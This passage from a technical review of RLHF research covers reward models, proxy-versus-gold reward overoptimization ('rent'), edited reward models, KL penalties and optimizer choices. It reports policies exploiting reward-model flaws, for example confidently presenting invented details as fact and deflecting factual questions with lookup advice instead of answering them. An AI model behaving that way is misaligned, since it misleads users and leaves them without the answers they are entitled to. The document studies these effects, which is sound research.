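For the four edited features, 20 of the 24 forecasts had the same sign for every parent, and all 20 were correct. But the predictor based on each feature's reward got the same 20 right. For headers and list markers, every change also went in the direction the researchers had pushed the reward, so anyone who knew the edit could have guessed it.

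The sizes of the changes are a better test of the two predictors. The covariance predictor explained 82 percent of the change in headers, list markers and length, while the direct-reward predictor, which uses the reward assigned to each feature, explained 50 percent. Nearly all of the difference comes from length, where the covariance predictor explained 84 percent and the direct-reward predictor explained 7 percent. None of the six edits changed the reward for length itself, but length rose under all of them because longer responses gained more reward. For headers alone, the direct-reward predictor did better, explaining 87 percent of the change compared with 71 percent.

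The 82 percent figure needs two qualifications. First, Wang and colleagues fixed the covariances in advance but estimated κ from the results, with one value per feature. This probably matters little, since the three values were close and a single shared κ also explained 82 percent. Second, they measured the explained share from zero, so predicting a rise common to all the edits counts toward it. In the published averages for length, predicting the same rise for every edit would explain 87 percent, and the covariance forecasts explain 91 percent. The covariance predictor correctly predicted that length would rise every time, which the price predictor did not, but it was less good at predicting which edits would raise length most.

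### Two missing edits

Edits 7 and 8 made responses so long that 48 and 30 percent of them, respectively, hit the length limit, compared with 2 to 3 percent under the placebo. Both edits were excluded under a rule, fixed in advance, that removed any edit for which this share exceeded 10 percent. With all eight edits included, the covariance predictor explains 83 percent of the response and the price predictor's share falls to 15 percent, so the exclusion did not favor the covariance predictor.

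Without edits 7 and 8, the design is unbalanced. They were the only edits that raised the penalty for summaries while lowering the penalty for headers, so in the remaining six, a higher penalty for summaries always comes with a higher penalty for headers. An appendix still reports estimates of the four main effects and one interaction, which is aliased with another. Including the overall average, that is six quantities estimated from six edits, so the edit averages leave no degrees of freedom for checking whether the model fits.

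This is a smaller problem than it would be in an ordinary factorial experiment. Wang and colleagues used the design mainly to produce a varied set of edits on which to test their forecasts. A forecast for edit 3 uses only the scores of that reward model and the placebo, so it doesn't depend on whether the other edits are balanced.

Because all the edits were tested with the same parents, seeds and prompt order, the starting policy and the optimizer can't explain differences between them, and the placebo rules out the general effects of retraining. However, the researchers trained each edited reward model only once. The 54 runs therefore cover only eight edits, six of them in the main analysis, each repeated on six parents that share a base model and differ only in the random seed of their earlier training. The results could differ for a larger policy, or for one that had not already learned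 to write headers over 600 training steps.

### Edits that change other behaviors

In this experiment, the side effect on length did no harm because the researchers were tracking it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Reward Bias Substitution* where the side effect was easier to miss. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against one reward model and varied only the length penalty, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four seeds per setting.

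As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 percent, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused both changes.

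Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to exploit the reward model moved from length to confidence. The covariance formula suggests a simpler explanation. Because Δr here is a negative multiple of length, anything more common in long responses should become rarer, including caveats and perhaps the working that leads to a correct answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A length penalty also did harm in the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, where two AI judges preferred the trained policy to its starting point 67 percent of the time without the penalty and 60 percent with it.

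Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of the edited reward model on fixed test data, such as a benchmark, can always catch such problems. They construct four starting policies and consider the same edit to the same reward model for each. The edit succeeds with one policy, succeeds but worsens another bias with the second, only moves the bias to another feature with the third, and overcorrects and lowers quality with the fourth. Everything a benchmark could measure about the reward model is identical in all four cases. The proof shows only that such cases exist in a simplified mathematical setting, not how common they are. It does explain why the covariance predictor needs samples from the policy the developer will train.

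### The ranking by rent reverses

Developers most want to know whether an edit will make responses better. Rent is a property of a response, like length, so Wang and colleagues substituted it for f and ranked the edits by its covariance with Δr. The last column of the table shows how much further each policy moved from its branch point than the placebo policy did, in KL distance per token.

| Edit | Forecast (covariance) | Change in rent, steps 20–30 | Change in rent, steps 160–200 | Extra KL distance |
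|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 | −0.001 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 | 0.069 |
| 2 | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 | 0.091 |

The forecast ranking of the edits matched their results almost perfectly over steps 20 to 30, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94, but by steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77. A team choosing among these edits after a 30-step trial run would have picked Edit 2, which had the best forecast and the best early result but ended as the worst edit, with the most rent.

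The gap between the best and worst edits grew from 0.05 standard deviations after about 25 steps to 0.23 at the end. By then every edit had produced more rent than the placebo, almost entirely because gold reward had fallen.

With only six edits, a correlation of −0.77 could be due to chance. The reversal occurred for all six parents, and it occurred again when the researchers equalized the spread of rewards and when they switched to GRPO. But all these runs used the same six edited reward models, so they confirm how these edits behave without showing how common reversals are.

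It is unclear why rent rose by 0.12. Changes in the five measured features would have lowered it by 0.01 on average, so the policies must have changed in ways that nobody measured. Rent rose most where the policy had moved furthest. Edits 1 and 2, which reduced the reward for headers, led to the largest extra distances, and their policies dropped two to three times as many headers as forecast. Wang and colleagues noticed these patterns only after seeing the results, and in a later test that raised and lowered feature rewards by equal amounts, gold reward did not consistently fall as distance increased.

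Reducing the reward for headers may also have been a poor idea from the start. Deleting only the headers and bold text from a response lowered its gold reward by 0.31 standard deviations but its proxy reward by only 0.17, so the proxy reward rose relative to the gold reward. The reward model evidently undervalued headers compared with their value to the reader.

The same calculation did much better on 13 earlier changes to the reward, such as length penalties and spot checks against the gold reward. Its correlation with the change in rent was 0.97 at step 100. The researchers already knew the outcomes when they designed the calculation, which weakens this evidence. The correlation for gold reward itself was only 0.40.

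### Replacing the reward model

Developers more often replace a reward model than adjust how much it rewards one feature at a time. Wang and colleagues took three of their parent models and continued training each with either the original reward model or one of three others from the earlier study. Two of these were built from Qwen, one trained on 20,000 pairs and the other on 80,000. The third was built from Llama and trained on 20,000 pairs. This time they fixed κ in advance at the values from the factorial runs.

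The covariance predictor explained 66 percent of the response and correctly predicted all seven stable directions. Rent fell with all three replacements, most with the larger Qwen data set and least with Llama, and this ranking was the same at steps 25 and 200. When the researchers added the other three parents, all 18 forecasts of whether rent would rise or fall were correct.

These forecasts lasted when the others reversed because the replacements had much larger effects. By the end of training, the Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs had lowered rent by 0.38 and raised gold reward by 0.27. None of the three replacements lowered the reward for headers, which fits the researchers' suspicion that such cuts caused the reversal, but three replacements are too few to test it.

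Two features of the experiment probably made the replacements look better than they would in practice. First, the researchers scored rent with the original reward model, and only the control run was still training on it, so almost any replacement would lower measured rent. Still, gold reward also rose with all three. Second, the earlier study by Wang and colleagues had used the gold reward to label the preference pairs, so a reward model trained on more of those pairs should agree more closely with the gold reward. A developer collecting noisier labels from people might gain less.

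The Llama replacement is especially informative because it was about as accurate as the original. Both ranked about 80 percent of held-out pairs correctly, while the Qwen model trained on the same number of pairs ranked 87 percent correctly. Switching to the Llama model still raised gold reward by 0.07. After 600 steps, the policies had probably learned to exploit the original's particular mistakes, and a reward model with different mistakes no longer rewarded the same behavior.

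*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) predicts the result of training on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. It compares each policy with the starting policy using the log of the ratio between the probabilities they assign to a response. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, its optimal policy's log ratio is the same weighted sum of the old policies' log ratios, apart from a constant for each prompt. When no exact combination exists, the method finds the closest fit on a small set of scored responses.

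They used it to predict the policy that training against an 8-billion-parameter reward model would produce, based on five policies trained against smaller reward models in the same series. The prediction matched the trained policy more closely than a second training run with the same reward model did. Some of that accuracy may come from combining several policies, which averages out their random differences.

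The method also estimates in advance how well the old policies cover a new reward. Three of the 23 predictions with good coverage failed to either recover half of the reward gain or get closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test whether the method can predict unintended effects, and their language models had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

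In one experiment, policies differed less than the rewards used to train them. Researchers trained the same starting policy separately on 20 rewards, each a simple rule such as vocabulary diversity or readability rather than a learned reward model. The changes in the policies' probabilities varied along about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. Ten policies trained with reward models from different developers showed a similar pattern. Two reward models can therefore score many responses differently and still change a policy in much the same way.

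## How do the optimizer and the KL penalty change what a reward model produces?

The same reward model can produce very different policies depending on the optimizer, the KL penalty and the length of training. These choices can also determine which of two reward models gives the better policy.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

PPO, RLOO and GRPO use the gaps between scores to update the policy, while accuracy measures only whether the scores rank responses correctly. The policy therefore learns little from a reward model that gives nearly the same score to everything it writes, even if the ranking is perfect.

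Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. Let V be the variance of a reward model's scores among the starting policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

c · V^(−1/3)

where c depends on the size of the gain, β, the maximum response length and the network. The bound holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy reward, whatever the reward model's accuracy. Shrinking the reward spread to a tenth divides V by 100 and makes the minimum time 4.6 times as long.

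The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient, which determines how the optimizer changes the weights, shrinks along with V. A small gradient could still grow quickly and speed up training, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small, which means the policy starts in a wide, flat region. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and it doesn't guarantee that training is fast when V is large.

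They also prove a result for a simplified policy in which each response has its own logit. For any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward, while training with an almost entirely inaccurate one can raise it quickly. This happens when the accurate model ranks all the likely responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, while the inaccurate model scores a single good response far above everything else and gets most of the remaining order wrong.

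Second, the best reward model can differ between policies. Suppose two reward models each reward a different good response. A policy will learn very slowly from whichever model rewards a response it almost never writes. Reward spread therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO, with another reward model as the gold reward. The proxy reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own responses. They also made a compressed copy of the gold reward, which ranks all responses in the same order as the original but with smaller gaps between their scores. They put all the reward models on a common scale.

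| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 66% | 73% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 62% | 75% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

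After one pass over the prompts, the variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in gold reward. The compressed gold reward trained the policy more slowly than less accurate proxies did, and for the first couple of passes a proxy worked better than the uncompressed gold reward. With longer training, the proxies' gains in gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

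These correlations cover six reward models, and the negative correlation depends on including the compressed copy. The five ordinary proxies rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so those runs can't separate the effects of the two. The compressed copy shows that low variance can outweigh perfect accuracy, but developers are unlikely to encounter a reward model like it.

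A second experiment used four public reward models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Which reward model raised gold reward the most depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the largest spread in its rewards for every policy, and training with it raised its own reward the most, but it did not produce the highest gold reward because it was inaccurate.

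### Does GRPO cancel the effect of reward spread?

Reward spread should matter less under GRPO, which divides the training signal by that spread, than under RLOO, which does not.

Dividing rewards by their spread can't fix every reward model with a small spread. Suppose a reward model scores one excellent response highly and all the common responses about the same. If the policy writes the excellent response 1 percent of the time, a group of eight samples will include it about 8 percent of the time. In the other groups, GRPO magnifies tiny differences among the common responses. Razin and colleagues similarly warn that multiplying all the rewards could amplify noise. When they tried it, the trends stayed the same.

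Two programs that both use GRPO can respond differently to the scale of a reward model's scores, depending on when they apply the KL penalty. If the developer divides the rewards by their standard deviation and then applies the penalty, doubling every score changes nothing. If the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward before dividing, doubling every score halves the penalty's relative weight.

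Wang and colleagues tested the role of spread with their edited reward models, whose spreads ranged from 0.97 to 1.56 times the placebo's. They repeated the experiment on three parents after rescaling each reward model so that all spreads started equal, then again with GRPO and the original scales. The table shows how much further the policies moved than the placebo policy, in KL distance per token, for the three edits with the largest spreads.

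| Edit | Spread relative to placebo | RLOO, original spread | RLOO, equal spread | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.091 | 0.059 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.069 | 0.047 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |

Equalizing the spreads cut the extra distance by a third to a half. It also cut the average length increase under these edits from 134 tokens to 68, partly because the new placebo policies wrote longer responses. The Spearman correlation between an edit's spread and its effect on length was 0.77 in the original runs (calculated from the published averages) and 0.03 with equal spreads.

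GRPO did not shorten the distances in the same way. This may be because these runs subtracted the KL penalty from the reward before the division, so a wider spread still weakened the penalty. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, that the edits with the widest spreads also changed the rewards for features the most. GRPO removes differences in scale but not in what the reward model favors.

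The optimizer made little difference to which behaviors changed. Under GRPO, the covariance forecast was correct for all 22 stable directions and explained 75 percent of the response. A version of the forecast that divides rewards by their spread, as GRPO does, was slightly better over the first 30 steps, explaining 90 percent instead of 86, but no better after 200. The experiment can't rule out larger optimizer effects elsewhere, because its reward spreads differed by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 2.4 among the reward models that Razin and colleagues used to train one policy.

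### Does the KL penalty only stop training early?

Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that two simple curves describe how gold reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL distance, then

gold reward = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n

gold reward = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant a sets the early gains, and b sets how quickly overoptimization reduces them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the same a worked for reward models of every size, but b was smaller for larger ones, so a larger reward model mainly delays overoptimization.

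The apparent advantage of a larger reward model depends on how far the policy has moved. The table shows two invented reward models with a = 1.

| b | Gold reward at KL 4 | Gold reward at KL 36 | Highest gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.62 | 1.36, at KL 7 |
| 0.4 | 1.45 | 1.70 | 1.79, at KL 20 |

The second reward model's advantage is 0.14 at the shorter distance and 1.08 at the longer one.

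In the same study, Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters at several strengths of KL penalty. The penalty raised the proxy reward the policy could reach at a given distance but did not change the gold reward at that distance. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping training early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty.

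How far a policy should move depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the allowed KL distance and M is the number of comparisons. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 100 therefore increases the useful KL distance by only log 100, or about 4.6. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, this rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The proof assumes that the gold rewards of different responses are independent, and the tests used best-of-n and direct reweighting of responses, so neither shows what an optimizer such as PPO would do.

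Wang and colleagues measured the effect of β in actual training. They continued three parents for 400 steps with either the placebo or a reward model that gave more reward for headers, bold text and list markers, at three values of β. The theory predicts that the difference after t steps is about

C·(1 − e^(−ηβt))/β

where η is the size of each update and C is the covariance of formatting with the change in reward. Early in training, this is close to C·η·t, so β drops out. Much later it approaches C/β. The penalty should therefore have no effect on how the policy first responds, but a large effect on where it ends up.

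The next table shows how many more formatting elements per response the policies wrote with the edited reward model than with the placebo. The numbers come from the curves that Wang and colleagues fitted to their results.

| Steps | β = 0.0025 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 400 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

The effect of β is clear by 400 steps, but a team that stopped after 10 would see no difference. Even at 400 steps, the effect is smaller than the theory predicts. Quadrupling β cut the final response by 47 percent instead of the predicted 75 percent, so the response fell roughly in proportion to 1/√β rather than 1/β.

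### A restraint that nobody set

Wang and colleagues suggest that the shortfall arises because training contains a hidden restraint that acts like an addition to β, which they estimate at 0.0065. Quadrupling β from 0.0025 to 0.01 would then raise the total restraint only from 0.009 to 0.0165 and cut the final response by 45 percent, close to what they observed. With this addition, a three-parameter model fits the curves about as well as a six-parameter one. If the estimate is right, more than half of the restraint at their usual β of 0.005 comes from something other than the KL penalty. But the estimates for individual parents range from 0.0034 to 0.0186.

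Wang and colleagues suggest that the restraint might come from the size of the updates or from clipping. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why clipping limits some changes more than others. PPO and GRPO typically stop pushing a token's probability further once it has risen or fallen by about 20 percent of its value when the responses were sampled. A token can therefore fall from 99 to 80 percent in one round of sampling, but a token that starts at 0.01 percent would need about 25 rounds to reach 1 percent, even though that change moves much less probability.

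Clipping could therefore slow a policy's response to a reward model that favors something the policy rarely writes. It is less convincing as an explanation for a response that levels off too soon, because it limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself but doesn't pull it back to its starting point. The main experiment by Qi and colleagues also used math problems with checkable answers instead of a learned reward model.

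A follow-up experiment by Wang and colleagues casts more doubt on the idea of a single hidden restraint. They raised and lowered the reward for formatting by equal amounts, with reward spreads close to the placebo's, and trained three parents at β = 0.00125, 0.005 and 0.02. The best estimate of the restraint was 0.0029 after the increase and zero after the decrease. At β = 0.02, the policy's response to the decrease was about 90 percent of what 1/β implies, but its response to the increase was only about a quarter.

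To find out why, Wang and colleagues recalculated the covariances on responses from the trained policies. At β = 0.02, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled during training. At β = 0.005, it had reversed for all three parents. The policies trained at this lower β wrote responses 110 to 170 tokens longer than the placebo policies did, and on those responses the edited reward model favored formatting more than the placebo did. The smaller β had let the policies move to responses on which the same reward model gave a different incentive. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers don't know why the reversal happened, but β changed the reward model's effect in a way that no fixed addition to β could capture.

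### Same reward, same distance, different policy

Two optimizers that reached the same reward at the same KL distance would produce equally good policies if the optimizer and the penalty affected only how far a policy moves. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* offers a small test of this. Its optimizer, KLQ, trains the model to predict the eventual reward, minus the KL penalty, of choosing each next token. The prediction contains the policy's probabilities, so improving it also changes the policy. The paper proves that these updates match those of a modified PPO.

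KLQ and PPO were each used to train policies with 1 billion parameters to summarize posts and to answer users. Over a range of KL penalties, the two methods had nearly the same curves of reward against KL distance, and most of the differences looked like noise. Yet GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, preferred the KLQ policy's responses at every penalty tested. KLQ may produce better text at the same reward and KL distance, but the judge compared responses to only 32 prompts per task, each in both orders. Even if the resulting 64 verdicts were independent, a win rate could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction. The repeated wins are also not independent evidence, because every penalty was tested on the same prompts.

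Replacing PPO with DPO is a larger change, because DPO has no separate reward model. It treats β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting policy's as the reward, and fits that to the preference data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with RLHF that trains a separate reward model, scoring each resulting policy by its gold reward minus the KL penalty. It shows that, with unlimited data and perfect optimization, which method gives the better policy depends on what the policy and reward model can represent.

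| | Policy can represent the optimum | Policy cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | RLHF is at least as good |
| Reward model cannot | DPO is at least as good | Either can be better |

Switching optimizers can therefore help with one reward model and hurt with another. Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Large, using a separate reward model to supply the true rewards. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last part. When DPO used fresh responses from the policy, RLHF did better with the weak policy and DPO did better with the weak reward model, as predicted. With both weakened, DPO did better, probably because the reward model was so weak. PPO's average lead of 0.7 points over DPO in the study by Ivison and colleagues may also depend on their reward models.

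A separate reward model has another advantage when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k affect people's preferences. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can scale with k·log(d)/n, while DPO's scales with d/n because DPO also has to learn how each token affects the value of what follows. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's error could be about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the reward model's advantage was clearest with the fewest pairs.

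DPO does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. Correcting for length changed the win rate a policy could reach at a given KL distance, but the win rate still fell with further optimization, possibly faster than without the correction.

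### Equal β, equal steps or equal KL distance?

Because the penalty and the optimizer change a reward model's effect, a comparison of two reward models has to hold something constant. A simple example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that both the proxy reward and the gold reward are normally distributed among the starting policy's responses, and that the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1. If the proxy has a spread of σ and a correlation of ρ with the gold reward, the optimal policy gains

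ρσ/β in gold reward, at a KL distance of σ²/(2β²)

Combining the two expressions gives a gain of ρ√(2·KL). At equal β the spread counts, but at equal KL distance it drops out.

Let reward model A have a spread of 2 and a correlation of 0.5, and let reward model B have a spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. These correlations correspond to accuracies of about 67 and 80 percent. For the early steps, assume that each update is small and that the update size times the number of updates is 0.2.

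| What the comparison holds equal | Gain with A | Gain with B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, trained to the optimum | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| Early steps, RLOO | 0.20 | 0.16 | A |
| Early steps, GRPO | 0.10 | 0.16 | B |
| KL distance of 2 | 1.00 | 1.60 | B |

Each of these comparisons is valid for a different purpose. The first shows what will happen if a developer swaps reward models in a pipeline without changing β. Comparing at equal steps shows which reward model gives more improvement for the same amount of training. Comparing at equal KL distance shows which one gives more improvement at that distance. This estimates a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of the reward model with distance held fixed. It can't show what the swap would do in practice, because the swap also changes the distance.

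Real experiments show similar reversals. In the runs by Razin and colleagues, proxies with a wide spread of rewards reached a higher gold reward than a perfectly accurate reward model with a narrow spread did in the same number of steps. But accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n improved gold reward more than PPO did at the same small KL distance, but when they compared the two methods by proxy reward instead of KL distance, PPO eventually reached a higher peak gold reward.

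Changing β can also reverse a ranking. The next table shows how much gold reward changed, relative to the placebo, when Wang and colleagues raised or lowered the reward for formatting by the same amount.

| β | Reward for formatting raised | Reward for formatting lowered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | −0.13 | −0.48 |
| 0.005 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Lowering the reward did far more harm at the smallest β and slightly less harm at the other two. At the smallest β, every response from the policy with the lowered reward hit the length limit, so the −0.48 partly reflects a failed run. The gaps at the larger values are only 0.04 and 0.01, averaged over three parents. But a team that tested only β = 0.005 and looked only at gold reward would have preferred to lower the reward. The team could have found some warning in the response lengths, because more than 10 percent of responses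 hit the limit in two of the three runs with the lowered reward.

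## How much depends on the starting model and the data?

Most of the experiments described so far trained every policy from the same starting model, so they can't show how much that model contributes. One exception is in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, which supplied the parent policies for the experiment on edited reward models. Wang and colleagues trained policies from two model families against reward models from the same two families.

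### Two policies crossed with two reward models

The researchers built a policy and a reward model from each of two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Both policies had the same supervised fine-tuning, and both reward models ranked 79.8 percent of held-out pairs correctly. The researchers trained all four combinations of policy and reward model with RLOO for 600 steps at β = 0.005, using three seeds for each.

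The main outcome was the capture index, the share of the gain in proxy reward that gold reward does not back:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

If training raises proxy reward by 2 standard deviations and gold reward by 1.2, the capture index is 0.4. An index above 1 means gold reward fell. The table shows the averages at the end of training.

| Policy | Qwen reward model | Llama reward model |
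|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Llama | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Replacing the Qwen policy with the Llama one raises the index by 0.22 on average, while replacing the reward model raises it by 0.04. The choice of policy accounts for about 97 percent of the variance among these four averages.

Wang and colleagues also asked the policies about 300 things that don't exist, including studies, laws and novels. The next table shows how often each policy presented invented details as fact.

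| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Qwen reward model | Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 83% | 97% | 17% |
| Llama | 95% | 100% | 30% |

This time, replacing the reward model changes the result by 75 percentage points on average, and replacing the policy changes it by 8. The reward model accounts for about 98 percent of the variance. The same 12 training runs therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the policy or the reward model matters more. The 8-point difference may not come from training at all, because the two policies were 12 points apart before it began. The Llama reward model cut the rate by 66 points in one policy and 65 in the other.

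Neither reward model could check facts, but each rewarded a different way of hiding that the policy didn't know the answer. On the two starting policies' responses, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest admissions of uncertainty. The Llama reward model scored the two equally on the Qwen policy's responses. It scored invention 0.56 standard deviations higher on the Llama policy's responses, yet training against it made that policy invent far less. During training against this reward model, both policies had apparently found that explaining how the user could look up the answer scored higher than either inventing details or admitting uncertainty. They did this even for ordinary factual questions, leaving 67 and 98 percent of them unanswered.

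The researchers attribute the Llama policies' higher capture index to a weaker starting policy, which left less real quality for training to bring out. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. One test would be to give the Llama policy more supervised fine-tuning first.

Other outcomes depend on both choices. The following effects are calculated from the published averages.

| Outcome | Llama policy instead of Qwen | Llama reward model instead of Qwen | Interaction |
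|---|---|---|---|
| Capture index | +0.22 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Invented details | +8 points | −75 points | +5 points |
| Factual questions left unanswered | +16 points | +73 points | +16 points |
| Response length | −203 tokens | +336 tokens | −91 tokens |

For unanswered questions, the interaction between policy and reward model is as large as the policy's main effect. Both policies left 10 percent unanswered after training with the Qwen reward model, so the choice of policy mattered only with the Llama reward model. The Qwen reward model also gave higher scores to formatted answers, but the two policies gained different amounts from this. Removing formatting eliminated 35 percent of the rent that the Qwen policy had gained from that reward model, but only 8 percent of the Llama policy's.

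Training barely changed the policies' tendency to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user, which stayed within 9 points of its starting value in every combination. Both reward models gave about the same score whether or not a response followed the suggestion, so they provided little incentive either way.

### Equal accuracy, unequal data

These results come from only two reward models and may not hold for others built from Qwen or Llama. The policy was trained with three seeds, but each reward model was trained only once. If another Llama reward model, trained with a different seed, rewarded invented details, the 75-point effect could shrink or disappear.

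The Llama reward model also needed 20,000 preference pairs to reach the accuracy that the Qwen reward model reached with 3,000. The researchers therefore couldn't match the two on both accuracy and amount of data, and they matched them on accuracy. That comparison suits a developer choosing between two finished reward models with similar scores. A developer who has a fixed set of preference pairs and wants to know which base model to train on them would need a comparison where both models are trained on the same amount of data.

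The capture index also depends on when we measure it. Wang and colleagues calculated it at a KL distance of 4, which the policies passed early in training before reaching distances between 112 and 261.

| Policy | Qwen reward model | Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Llama | 0.45 | 0.17 |

(A negative index means that gold reward rose more than proxy reward.)

At this KL distance, switching to the Llama reward model lowers the index by 0.28 with either policy, which is nearly as large as the policy's effect of 0.31. By step 600, the same switch raises the index slightly. Each of the four numbers has a margin of error of about 0.1, so noise is unlikely to explain the change. But the early comparison is at equal KL distance and the later one is at an equal number of steps, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from longer training and how much from the different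 basis of comparison.

### Does sharing a family matter?

In a crossed experiment, the interaction between the choice of policy and the choice of reward model measures the effect of taking both from the same family. At the end of training, the capture index averages 0.535 for matched pairs and 0.52 for mismatched pairs. At a KL distance of 4, the difference is 0.002 (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.10). Wang and colleagues also ran best-of-n with a third family, OLMo 2, and found a difference of 0.006 between matched and mismatched pairs when the reward models were equally accurate.

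Reward models overrated responses from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations compared with reward models from other families. But this bonus was present before any selection and barely changed as n rose to 256. A bonus given to nearly all of a policy's responses cancels out when the optimizer compares those responses with each other.

This null result seems to conflict with the loss of 5 or 6 points that Malik and colleagues found when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy. The Llama reward models themselves may have caused that loss, rather than the mismatch. The results may also differ because Malik's lineages differed only in later training, while the families in the crossed experiment differed in pretraining. Another possible explanation is that every reward model in the crossed experiment was trained on equal shares of responses from all three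 families, so none had more data from its own family than from the others. A match could still help in ordinary practice, where the preference data often comes from one model.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model in their own pipeline instead of downloading the finished model. The null result gives no reason to reject this advice, but it does suggest that developers needn't avoid a reward model only because it shares the policy's pretraining.

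### How much preference data?

The amount of preference data mattered more than the choice of starting policy in the best-of-n experiments. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from all three families on 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from each of the three starting policies.

| Preference pairs | Average capture index | Range across policy families |
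|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 0.37–0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 0.22–0.27 |
| 80,000 | 0.17 | 0.15–0.18 |

Increasing the data sixteenfold lowered the index by 0.25, while the policy families never differed by more than 0.07. The first fourfold increase helped about twice as much as the second.

The gold reward labelled these pairs, so more data probably helped more than it would have with noisy human labels. The researchers also discarded pairs whose gold scores were nearly equal, which made the labels even cleaner. They did not repeat the full comparison of data sizes with RLOO, which moves the policy much further than best-of-n does.

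The kind of data also matters, but its effect depends on the task and on the reward model's base model. In reward models trained by Malik and colleagues, Skywork preference data raised benchmark scores more on safety and staying on topic, while Tulu data raised them more on factuality. Combining the two gave a higher average score than either alone, whatever the base model. For math, the base model mattered far more than the data, and reward models built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat even those built from Llama models ten times the size. These scores measure the reward models' accuracy, not the quality of policies trained with them.

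### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

If a reward model's scores partly come from its base model, then some of the reward model's apparent effect is due to pretraining. Christian and colleagues tested how much preference data it takes to remove the base model's influence. They trained new pairs of reward models, each with one model built from Llama and one from Gemma, on identical data with identical settings. They then tracked the gap between Llama's preference for words about achievement and Gemma's preference for words about relationships.

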